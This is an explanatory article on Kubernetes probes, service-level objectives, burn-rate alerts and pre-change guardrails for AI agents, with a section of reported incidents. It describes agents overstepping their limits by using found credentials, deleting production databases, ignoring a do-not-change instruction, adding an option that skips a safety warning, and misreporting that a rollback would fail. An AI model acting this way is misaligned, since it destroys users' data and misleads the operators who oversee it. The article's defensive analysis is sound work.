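# Health checks and service-level guardrails for AI agents that change production systems

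## What are health checks and service levels, and what do AI agents change in production?

A health check is an automatic test of whether running software works. A service level is a measure of how well a service meets its users' needs, such as the share of their requests that succeed. Companies that run websites, payment systems and other online services use both to notice failures and to decide whether a change to the live system should go ahead. Until recently, engineers made those changes themselves or wrote scripts to make them. Some changes are now made by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as command lines and cloud interfaces. Cloud providers already sell agents for this work.

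"Production" means the live systems and data that users depend on, as opposed to test copies. A change is any action that alters production, such as deploying new code, editing a configuration, restarting or deleting something, or scaling, which means adding or removing copies of a program. Change is the number one source of outages, according to *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter in one of Google's books on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running. This was true before any agent had access to production, and the checks that engineers built in response now apply to agents.

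### One change, from decision to machine

Suppose an online shop runs its web service as four identical copies on a cluster, a pool of machines managed by Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to run their software. Each copy runs in a container (a program bundled with the files it needs), and each container runs in a Pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a machine. Each of the shop's containers has a memory limit of 1 gibibyte (GiB), or 1,024 mebibytes (MiB). An alert reports that Kubernetes cannot find a machine with enough free memory for another service's new Pods. An agent investigates, finds that the shop's containers typically use about 300 MiB each, and decides to lower their limit to 512 MiB.

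The decision seems sensible. Kubernetes assigns Pods to machines by the memory they request, so it won't place a new Pod on a machine whose memory is fully reserved, even if most of that memory is unused. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that when a container has a limit but no request, Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the request. The shop has therefore been reserving 4 GiB while using little more than 1 GiB, and halving the limit frees 2 GiB.

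The language model inside the agent cannot touch the cluster, because all it produces is text. The agent's developers supply it with descriptions of the available tools. When the model's output names a tool and the arguments for it, ordinary program code around the model reads that output, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. This exchange is a tool call, and an agent's work is a long chain of them. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in network and IT operations, describe agents that select tools, keep track of where they are across many steps, and revise the plan as new evidence arrives. For the shop, the tool is a command line and the call is one line long:

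`kubectl set resources deployment/shop -c=web --limits=memory=512Mi`

The program `kubectl` turns this line into a request to the cluster's API server, the component through which people and programs read and change the cluster. Switch's *Access Control*, a guide from the operator of the Swiss academic network, describes the three stages the request then passes through. Authentication establishes whose account sent the request. Authorisation determines whether that account has permission for the action. Admission control applies further rules and policies, and if any admission module rejects the request, it fails immediately, according to Kubernetes. If the request passes all three stages and a validation step, the API server writes the result to its store, but no machine has changed yet.

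The server has stored a description of how the shop should look. Kubernetes calls such an object a "record of intent". Its *spec* holds the desired state and its *status* holds the current one. Controllers, which are programs running in endless loops, compare the two and act to make the current state match the desired one. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on until the room reaches the set temperature. In this approach, called declarative configuration, whoever makes a change specifies the result and leaves the steps to the system. This makes clusters good at repairing themselves, since a controller starts a replacement when a Pod dies. But controllers also work toward a mistaken desired state as persistently as a correct one, because nothing in the loop tests whether the desired state is a good one.

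The shop's object is a Deployment, which contains a template for its Pods. Kubernetes' *Deployments* explains that any edit to the template starts a rollout, in which the controller starts Pods with the new limit and removes old ones a few at a time. By default, the number of Pods may fall no more than 25% below the desired number and rise no more than 25% above it, so the shop has between three and five Pods throughout. On each machine, a program called the kubelet passes the new limit to the container runtime, the software that starts containers, and the runtime configures the Linux kernel to enforce it. If a container then tries to use more than 512 MiB, the kernel may kill one of its processes.

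The same change could have reached the machines by other routes, and the route affects which checks apply. Operators can resize a running Pod in place, a feature that became stable in Kubernetes 1.35. Resizing this way doesn't edit the template, so it triggers no rollout, and a check that watches only rollouts will miss it. The agent could also have edited a configuration file under version control, where a reviewer would have read the edit first, but it used a direct command instead. Kubernetes recommends direct commands for development projects and lists their drawbacks: they do not fit into change review, they leave no audit trail attached to the change, and the only record of the result is the live system. The cluster can log requests, but the log doesn't show why a request was made. If an engineer later replaces the object from a file that still specifies 1 GiB, the old limit will return.

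### Startup, readiness and liveness

While the new Pods start, the kubelet tests them with probes, the health checks built into Kubernetes. All three types are optional, and Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes a different consequence for each.

| Probe | What it tests | When it runs | What follows repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Whether the application has finished starting | At startup only; the other two wait for it to pass | The kubelet kills the container, and a Deployment's containers then restart |
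| Readiness | Whether the container can take requests at the moment | Throughout the container's life | Traffic to the Pod stops, but the container keeps running |
| Liveness | Whether the container has got stuck beyond recovery | Throughout, once startup is over | The kubelet restarts the container |

A probe can run a command inside the container, fetch a web page from it, open a network connection to it, or make a remote procedure call to it in a standard format. By default, the kubelet probes every ten seconds, waits one second for an answer, and acts after three failures in a row, so it takes 20 to 30 seconds to act on a frozen container.

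Restarting a container is more drastic than withholding traffic from it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a common arrangement is for the readiness and liveness probes to fetch the same page, with the liveness probe tolerating more failures. A failing container then stops receiving traffic before the kubelet restarts it. If the application depends on a database, the readiness probe can also test that connection, while the liveness probe checks only the application, presumably because restarting a web server would not fix a broken database. A badly designed liveness probe can itself cause an outage. Under heavy load the containers answer slowly, the kubelet restarts them, and the remaining containers take on more load and fail too.

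In the shop example, most requests fit in 512 MiB, but exporting a year of orders takes 700 MiB, so the kernel kills the worker process building the export. When a process dies, Kubernetes restarts the container only if that process was its main one. Here the main process is a small supervisor that starts another worker, so the container keeps running. The startup probe passed several minutes ago, and the readiness and liveness probes each get a normal reply from a status page that needs almost no memory. Every large export fails even though all three probes pass on all four Pods.

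Memory is only one way to arrive there. The documentation describes several properties of probes that leave room for the same outcome:

- An HTTP probe counts any status code from 200 to 399 as success and ignores what the page contains. An error message sent with code 200 passes. So does a redirect to a different host, which the kubelet does not follow; it merely logs a warning.
- A probe over HTTPS skips the verification of the security certificate. Browsers will refuse an expired certificate that the probe accepts.
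- The probe goes by default to the Pod's own network address, so a fault in the load balancer or the domain name in front of the Pod does not show.
- A TCP probe needs only an open port, even if the container closes the connection straight away.
- If a container has no probe of a given type, the kubelet treats the result as a success.

These are reasonable choices for deciding whether to restart a container or send it traffic. But it is a mistake to treat a pass as proof that the change worked, and an agent is rather prone to this mistake because of what its tools return. After the shop's rollout, `kubectl rollout status` prints that the Deployment has "successfully rolled out" and exits with code 0, the conventional signal for success. If the agent's success check (the test that decides whether a change worked) only reads that line, the agent will close the case while the exports are still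 broken.

### Indicators, objectives, agreements and budgets

To see the failing exports, the shop has to count the outcomes of real requests. The standard vocabulary for this comes from Google's engineering books. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes three terms that people often confuse.

A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity that reflects what users experience. In its later workbook, Google recommends expressing it as the ratio of good events to all events, so that 100% means nothing is broken. For the shop, that could be successful requests divided by total requests. For speed, it is better to measure the share of requests that finish within a set time, because averages can hide slow requests. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds and 5% of requests take 20 times as long, but the slow requests are hardly visible in the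 average. Server logs omit requests that never reached the server. Code running in the customer's browser can capture slow or broken pages, but it requires more machinery to build and keep running.

A service-level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an indicator over a period, such as 99.9% success over 30 days. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a promise to customers that carries a consequence if it is broken, often a refund. Google observes that people who speak of an "SLA violation" nearly always mean a missed objective, whereas a breach of the actual agreement might lead to a court case.

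The error budget is 100% minus the objective, so a 99.9% objective leaves a budget of 0.1%. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the shop can be completely down for 43.2 minutes in that period and still meet its objective. If the budget is counted in requests, a service that receives 3 million in the period can fail 3,000 of them, and a single outage that fails 1,500 uses half the budget. Partial failures use the budget in proportion, so if one request in ten fails, the budget lasts 432 minutes.

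How quickly the money is going matters more for a live change than how much is left. Burn rate, as Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines it, is the speed at which a service uses its budget relative to the speed that would use it up exactly at the end of the period:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ (100% − objective)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts the full 30 days, or 720 hours. At a burn rate of 14.4, it lasts 50 hours (720/14.4), so each hour uses 2% of the budget. The calculation for a 99.9% objective follows.

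| Burn rate | Error rate | Budget lasts | Share of budget used in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30 days | 0.14% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 5 days | 0.83% |
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 50 hours | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 43.2 minutes | More than all of it |

Google suggests paging an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over the past hour or 6 over the past six hours, and opening a ticket when it exceeds 1 over three days. Each rule also has a second, shorter window (five minutes for the one-hour rule) so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

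If large exports make up 1.5% of the shop's requests, the burn rate is 15 and the budget will be gone in two days. With no earlier errors, the one-hour average crosses the 14.4 threshold after 60 × 14.4/15 minutes, or just under 58. A total outage would cross it in 52 seconds. The alert does catch the bad memory limit, but a rollout across four Pods takes only a few minutes. An alert on its own can therefore end the harm, but it comes too late to keep the change from reaching most users.

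These numbers work badly for some services. A service that receives ten requests an hour has a budget of seven failures a month, and a single stray error uses 13.9% of it, so an alert may mean very little. An objective of 99.999% permits only 26 seconds of total failure a month, less time than many monitoring systems need to collect their data. Google's answer to this second problem is to limit exposure in advance. If a change that breaks everything reaches only 1% of users at first, the budget lasts 43 minutes instead of 26 seconds.

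Companies normally make the internal objective stricter than the customer agreement. If the shop had promised its business customers 99.5% availability, the contract would allow 216 minutes of downtime in 30 days, while the objective would allow only 43.2. The difference gives the company time to find and fix a problem before it owes refunds. Google calls this a safety margin and says it leaves room for engineering work that slightly reduces performance. The margin also helps with automatic limits on agents, because a rule that acts when the objective is in danger, rather than when the contract's figure is reached, will halt an agent's changes before the contract is broken.

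### Where a check can act

A guardrail is a limit that software outside the agent enforces, whatever the agent decides. A gate is a guardrail that holds a change back until stated checks pass. For any change, a guardrail can go in three places.

**Before execution**, a check can use only the description of the change. An engineer or a program can run `kubectl diff`, which prints the difference between a proposed configuration file and the live cluster, as Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* demonstrates. The API server's field validation detects unrecognised field names but cannot detect unreasonable numbers. Kubernetes warns that a memory figure of `400m` requests 0.4 bytes, because the "m" means thousandths, when the person who typed it probably meant 400 megabytes. An admission rule written for the purpose could have stopped the agent's change by refusing any limit below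 the service's peak memory use over the past month. A mistake caught at this point does not affect users, but someone has to have thought of it in advance.

**During a partial rollout**, some Pods run the new version and can show how it behaves. If they fail their readiness probes, the Deployment controller stops replacing old Pods, and after 600 seconds without progress it marks the rollout as stalled. Other software must handle any further response, such as a rollback (a return to the recorded earlier state). A standard rollout also doesn't check error rates. The shop's exports would fail on the first new Pod, and the controller would still continue to the fourth. Stopping at the first Pod requires an additional tool that compares the new Pods with the old ones, usually on a small share of traffic known as a canary.

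**After the change**, indicators and burn-rate alerts cover the whole service, so they can reveal failures that nobody foresaw. They can also trigger a rollback or another mitigation (an action that ends or reduces the effect on users, whether or not anyone knows the cause). By then, however, the failure is already affecting users.

Bilal and colleagues describe an on-call case that uses more than one of these places. Response times breach an objective after a routine deployment. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish the likely causes, and proposes a remedy. Any action that writes to the system must then go through policy checks, a test that essential properties still hold, and a canary with rollback triggers.

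### What differs when the author is an agent

Google describes running a service as a loop: measure the indicators, compare them with the objectives, work out what needs to happen, and do it. Software has long done the measuring and comparing, and ordinary automation has also taken some of the actions, within rules engineers set in advance. An agent also takes over working out what needs to happen, which changes the conditions under which all the checks above operate.

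Speed is the most obvious difference. Bilal and colleagues compare an agent's procedure to an experienced operator's, repeated faster and across more interfaces. A person who changes a memory limit tends to check a dashboard or take a break afterwards, and those pauses give slow indicators time to change. An agent could make dozens of further changes in the 58 minutes before the shop's alert fires, leaving whoever investigates with dozens of possible causes. Kubernetes does not impose a pause either. If a second edit to a Deployment arrives during a rollout, the controller abandons the half-finished version and immediately starts rolling out the newer one.

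The number of changes probably rises too, because an agent makes each one easier to attempt. More changes use up more of the error budget, even if each is no riskier than a change made by a person. Suppose one change in a hundred causes a failure that uses 20% of the month's budget. Each change then uses 0.2% on average, so fifty changes a month use 10% of the budget and five hundred use all of it.

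Permissions are a less visible problem. The API server authenticates an account but cannot determine who or what composed the request. When an engineer starts an agent in her own terminal, `kubectl` will typically send her credentials. The agent can then do whatever she can do, including things she would never have asked it to do, and the cluster's log records her name. Kubernetes also supports service accounts, which are identities for programs. A team can give an agent its own service account with narrower rights, but setting one up takes more work than using the engineer's access.

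Agents also vary between runs. A script issues the same commands every time, so a team can review it once and reuse it with some confidence. A language model usually samples its words from a range of probable ones, and an agent adapts its plan to whatever its queries return, so the same alert on two nights may lead to a restart on one and a new memory limit on the other. A team that has watched the first run go well knows only a little about the second. Bilal and colleagues point out that interpretation and execution now form a single flow, so a misread dashboard or a vague instruction can lead to a change that takes a service down. A gate that inspects each action as it arrives at the API server still works, because it does not depend on knowing the plan.

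## What has gone wrong when AI agents acted on live systems?

The best-documented failures are deletions. Between December 2025 and September 2026, agents doing ordinary development or repair work erased a car-rental software company's database, the infrastructure of an online course platform, the data behind a hobby website and, according to the Financial Times, an environment inside Amazon's cloud. The agents had the necessary access, and the systems ran their commands as they would have run an engineer's. Most of the data was recovered, in two cases only because the hosting company held a copy that its customer could not see.

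### PocketOS and the all-purpose token

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company kept its data on Railway, a cloud hosting platform. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The agent ran into a mismatch, searched the company's files for credentials and found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. It used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request for a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. By Crane's account, the whole sequence took about nine seconds.

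Crane then asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer in a post, a copy of which is on Readwise. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the company's test environment, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence about the real reason, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, and the explanation can be plausible without being accurate.

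What the token allowed is easier to establish, because both sides agree on it. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he complains that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, concedes most of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

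Accounts of the recovery differ, mainly because people wrote them at different times. In a post more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the volume's backups had been deleted with it, that his latest usable copy was three months old, and that Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry whose summary is machine-written, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up backups, and Abdelwahab reports that the company used them to restore all the data. Crane confirmed the recovery in a message of 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces.

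The customer had good reason to contradict Railway if data was still missing, so his confirmation is stronger evidence than the OECD summary. The 30-hour figure also looks like a misreading, since Crane wrote 30 hours in, while the data was still missing. Going by the two dates, he waited about three days. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that rental businesses lost recent reservations and customer records in the meantime, and that PocketOS staff reconstructed them from payment receipts and emails.

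PocketOS was lucky that Railway could reverse its deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's help forum, another paying customer asked for the same recovery after a command inside the database had removed its tables. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, an infrastructure-level event for which Railway keeps a snapshot. A command inside a database leaves the volume in place, so Railway has no deleted volume to restore.

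An agent's account of what it has broken is no more reliable than its account of why. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that the coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, had deleted his production database even though he had told it not to change anything. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but when he tried one, it worked.

### Ordinary commands, wrong targets

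A request to delete a volume looks dangerous, but in several other cases the agent ran a command that was reasonable for the job, and the command's target was what made it harmful.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. He tells the story under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was moving a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the commands. He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files and records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev had just changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. The sequence then went as follows:

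1. Terraform found no state file, treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder over from the old laptop, state file included, so that the agent could compare the two sets.
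3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform's production systems. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, since removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded right to him, and he let it run.

The command deletes whatever the state file lists. It removed the database and its automatic snapshots, the private network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the platform. The platform had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev bought a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and a support engineer found a snapshot that did not appear in his own console. AWS restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

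Grigorev was watching the agent work, had already stopped it once that evening, and knows the tool well enough to teach it, as he says in an interview with Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, one command could destroy both. He blames himself for the loss. Fortune (2026) likewise traces it to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from the duplicates.

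In the July 2026 case, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair problems by itself. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes how the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. The command compares two versions of a structure, and to do so it can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent supplied the live database's address as the address of the shadow.

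Prisma, the company behind the tool, confirms that it wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries. Two of the tables disappeared because the agent rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder that did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, and the site was not a critical service. The incident shows that a command called "diff" can change data, although the Kubernetes command of the same name does not.

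Prisma cites a second case, in which a request to add one field to a database ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at production. The company admits that its error messages made such accidents easier. When a safety warning stopped an automated run, the message included the option that would skip the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task could add that option.

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project that analysed stock-options data, without touching the originals. The old copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere, here the live ones. The agent wrote a cleanup script that, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, protected the top-level links but not those in subfolders. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, of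 which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were live work. It also destroyed the stored history that might have restored them, and the developer had no copy elsewhere. TechRadar's *I broke something* adds that ten other repair jobs in the same session went smoothly. The files were on the developer's own computer, not on a service with users, and the only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

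Most of these reports involve Claude, but the pattern is not limited to it. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a case involving Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The user asked for help with administrator access to a trial app. The agent tried to reset a password and, by its own later explanation, deleted every table in the process. The user had only a few active clients and was re-entering their data by hand.

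### Did an AI cause Amazon's outage?

The one case at a large cloud provider is also the most disputed. In December 2025, AWS had an interruption in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. According to Reuters' summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Its sources were anonymous Amazon employees. According to the version in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it encountered the problem.

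Amazon published a serious rebuttal. It says the cause was user error: an engineer's role had the wrong access settings, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through a manual action. It also says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports a spokesperson's statement that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action and that users configure what it may do. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* places the affected region in mainland China.

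In its rebuttal, Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the outage but does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, goes too far in arguing that Amazon confirms the core of the story while playing it down. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length. An interruption of thirteen hours, or 780 minutes, would use up the region's error budget for 18 months if Cost Explorer had the same 99.9% objective as the shop in the earlier example.

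Much of the dispute is over what counts as the cause. The deletion required both a role that permitted it and something that chose to do it. Amazon is right that fixing the role removes the danger whoever holds it, and a company can enforce access settings in a way that it cannot enforce good judgement. But the risk depends on how often such a deletion would happen, as well as on whether "any tool could have done this". An engineer with the same excessive access, asked to fix a fault in a cost report, would probably not start by deleting the environment. If agents do so more often than people, the same misconfigured role is more dangerous when an agent holds it. Nobody has published figures that would show whether they do. Amazon seems to have seen more to fix than a single role, since its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production.

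A few weeks later, in March 2026, the Financial Times suggested that AI-written code had caused several outages on Amazon's retail site. Amazon had a better case this time. It replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool at all, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, no agent acted on production. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, which is a containment failure regardless of what caused the mistake.

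Later stories have blamed agents, or AI in general, on weaker evidence. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted a finished season of a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The show still had to be edited again, and its premiere was delayed until 2027.

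In November a run of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan, US air traffic and the National Security Agency, and some people suspected a cyberattack. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, reports Senator Mark Warner's alternative explanation that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that organisations install several fixes at once, on systems that were not built for such rapid change. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also connects some of the failures with these patches. The air traffic failure, however, began with one faulty router in Arkansas, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). Warner's explanation concerns AI that finds flaws, not agents that change live systems, so these outages are a different kind of case from PocketOS. They still fit the older observation that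 change is the main source of outages, and they suggest that AI can increase the number of changes without making any itself.

### Would an alert have come in time?

The table takes the five most detailed cases of an agent reportedly making the change. A "service metric" here means a service-level indicator.

| Case | Speed of harm | Recovery | Could a service metric have warned in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
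| PocketOS | About 9 seconds, one API call | Complete, after about three days, from the host's off-site copies | No |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Unpublished | Service returned after 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Not before the deletion |
| DataTalks.Club | One command, within about an hour of starting work | Database restored after 24 hours, from a snapshot that AWS found | Not before the command; possibly while it ran |
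| Opus 5 and the hobby website | One command, about ten minutes into the session | Most content, from backups and other sources | No |
| Stock-options project | 103 seconds | None reported | No service to measure; a count of deleted files could have |

Checks made after the fact cannot prevent an instant deletion. The one-hour burn-rate alert from the shop example needs 52 seconds of total outage before it fires, and PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds. A quicker alert would not have helped, because the service was working normally until the request arrived and there was nothing for an indicator to detect. The loss of backups would never have shown in an indicator, because users do not notice that a backup is missing until they need it.

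As a general rule, though, the lesson claims too much. A check after the change can still save the data if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the loss is permanent

Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion. The later checks failed because a deletion made through the API took effect immediately, and the customer could not reverse it alone. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour delay before the data was erased would probably have been enough to save it. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay. This protects the data, but the service would presumably still be down until someone reversed the deletion.

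In both cases, recovery took much longer than detection, so a perfect alert would have saved only minutes. Crane spent ten minutes raising the alarm and about three days waiting for his data. Grigorev checked his site after the command finished, found it down, and then needed 24 hours to get the database back.

Slower deletions give a guardrail more time to act. The script in the stock-options case removed about 540 files a second. A limit of 7,332, the number of files the job called for deleting, would have stopped it after roughly 14 seconds, with about 48,000 files still in place. `terraform destroy` also works through a list, removing whatever depends on a database before the database itself. An alert on failed requests might therefore have fired while Grigorev's data still existed, but it would have saved the data only if it halted the command automatically.

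The public record contains almost no slow failures like the shop's broken exports, which are the kind of harm that service-level objectives catch best. Such failures may not be rare, because they are less likely to be publicized. Thousands of people will share the story of a founder who loses a database in nine seconds, while a slightly raised error rate ends up in an internal ticket, quite possibly with no mention of who or what made the change.

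### The missing denominator

No public source counts the agent changes that went well, so these cases cannot give a failure rate. Five serious incidents in 10,000 changes to live systems would be one in 2,000, which would alarm most operations teams, but five in ten million would be one in two million. A fair comparison would also need the rate at which people break things while doing the same work, since people were deleting production databases long before agents were in use.

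The same problem applies to how often Claude appears in the reports. Claude may be more prone to such errors, or more developers may simply give it access to live systems, and it is impossible to tell which without usage figures for each model. Most of the cases also come from small companies and individuals without an operations team. Only the Cost Explorer case comes from an organisation with mature release procedures.

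Many of the accounts come from companies with something to sell or defend. Abdelwahab's post about PocketOS also recommends Railway's own agent and tools. Prisma describes the dangers of its older commands in a post about protecting databases from agents. Rootly, which published the interview with Grigorev, sells incident management software. Amazon was defending Kiro. These interests don't make the accounts false, but the most useful statements are those that went against the speaker's own interest. Railway admitted that its API had no undo, Grigorev admitted that he had never fully tested his backups, and Crane confirmed that the data was back.

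Public incident collections have these weaknesses and some others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, its entry for the Opus 5 case, lists three reports: the developer's Reddit post and two web articles about the same event. One of the articles dates the event to early August 2026, although Antipov had described it on 30 July. The entry is carefully worded ("reportedly"), but anyone who counts reports will count one developer's story three times. PocketOS appears in both this database and the OECD's. A collection that relied on the first day's headlines for the Swedish television story would include an agent deletion that, according to the broadcaster, never happened.

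The cases show that an agent can cause harm through a token with too much access, an old state file, a live address in the wrong field, or a link that leads out of a test folder. They are weaker evidence of how much each one adds to the risk. Every agent here had more access than its task required, but the same may be true of thousands of agents that have never deleted anything. To measure how much the extra access matters, a company would have to record every change its agents make, including harmless ones, along with the permissions the agent had at the time, and then publish the totals.

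## What can be checked before an agent's change runs?

Only a check that runs before the change can prevent an instant deletion. Several such checks exist, and most are older than AI agents. They examine different inputs, so one check can miss a change that another would stop.

Suppose the online shop keeps its orders in a database that runs on the cluster as three copies, numbered 0 to 2, each with its own 100 GiB storage volume. Copy 0 takes all the writes and the others serve reads. Before a sale, an agent proposes two edits. The first raises the number of copies from three to eight. The second changes a storage setting so that Kubernetes deletes a copy's volume when scaling down removes that copy. By default, Kubernetes would keep the volume. The shop will return to three copies after the sale, and the agent doesn't want it to keep paying for five unused volumes.

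Both edits are defensible, but they make it unsafe to scale the database to zero. If an engineer later does so for an hour of maintenance, Kubernetes will, without anyone issuing a delete command, delete the volume of every copy, including the one that takes the writes.

### Instructions, tools and credentials

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never delete production data". This makes the model less likely to write a forbidden command, but the code that runs the tool calls doesn't check commands against it, so a forbidden command still runs if the model writes one. Replit's agent made changes even though Jason Lemkin had told it not to change anything. The agent also reads logs, tickets and web pages, and text planted in any of them can counteract the instruction. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that the possible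 damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of those abilities. In the shop's case, the instruction wouldn't even rule out the agent's change, since the change itself deletes nothing.

Developers can limit what an agent is able to do by giving it narrower tools. For example, they could replace its command line with a tool that only sets the number of database copies and accepts one whole number between two and eight. That tool cannot drop a table, whatever the model writes. The agent also becomes less flexible, because a command line can handle problems that nobody built a tool for.

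Scoped credentials set a second limit, at the system that receives the request. In Kubernetes, a role can let an account read and edit one named database but not delete it. The API server checks the account, the action and the target, and refuses any combination that no role allows. Both of the agent's edits pass this check, because it doesn't cover values and a role can't limit edits to one field of an object. An account that may change the number of copies may also set it to zero, and an account that may edit the storage setting may also replace the database software.

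A narrow credential only helps if the agent cannot reach a broader one. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file.

### Dry runs and plans

A dry run sends the real request to the real server and stops before anything takes effect. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, runs its validation and admission checks, and returns the object it would have stored. If the cluster uses admission extensions, the server processes a dry run only if they all declare that dry runs have no side effects. The `prisma migrate diff` command that emptied the hobby website had no such protection.

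For the shop, comparing the result with the live object gives four lines:

```
-  replicas: 3
+  replicas: 8
-  whenScaled: Retain
+  whenScaled: Delete
```

A reviewer who knows the second field will stop there. The dry run rejects only what the server would reject, such as a request that exceeds a quota. According to the Knative project, which makes a system for running services on Kubernetes, controllers do not act during a dry run, no Pods start, and the server contacts no external systems. So the shop doesn't learn whether its storage provider has room for five more volumes, or what the new setting will do when someone scales to zero.

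Terraform's equivalent is the plan, which compares the configuration files with the state file and the live resources, then lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. This helps reveal when a small edit has large consequences. For example, if the shop rented its database from AWS and the agent switched on storage encryption, the plan would mark the database for replacement, so Terraform would delete it and create a new, empty one. A script can read the plan and reject it if it would destroy a database. But the plan depends on a correct state file. A plan made from Grigorev's old file would have accurately listed what Terraform was going to delete, but those would have been the wrong resources.

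### Rules at the control system

The shop can turn what the reviewer knew into a rule that the server applies to every request:

```
WHEN anyone creates or edits a production database:
    REFUSE if copies < 2 or copies > 5
    REFUSE if removing a copy would delete its volume
IF this rule cannot be evaluated: REFUSE
```

Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* shows that such a check takes little code. Its example limits a Deployment to five copies with the expression `object.spec.replicas <= 5`. A separate object, the binding, sets where the policy applies and what happens when a request breaks it. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* lists three possible actions. Audit records the violation and Warn sends a warning to whoever made the request, but only Deny refuses the request. An agent can ignore a warning, just as it could ignore the shop's prompt.

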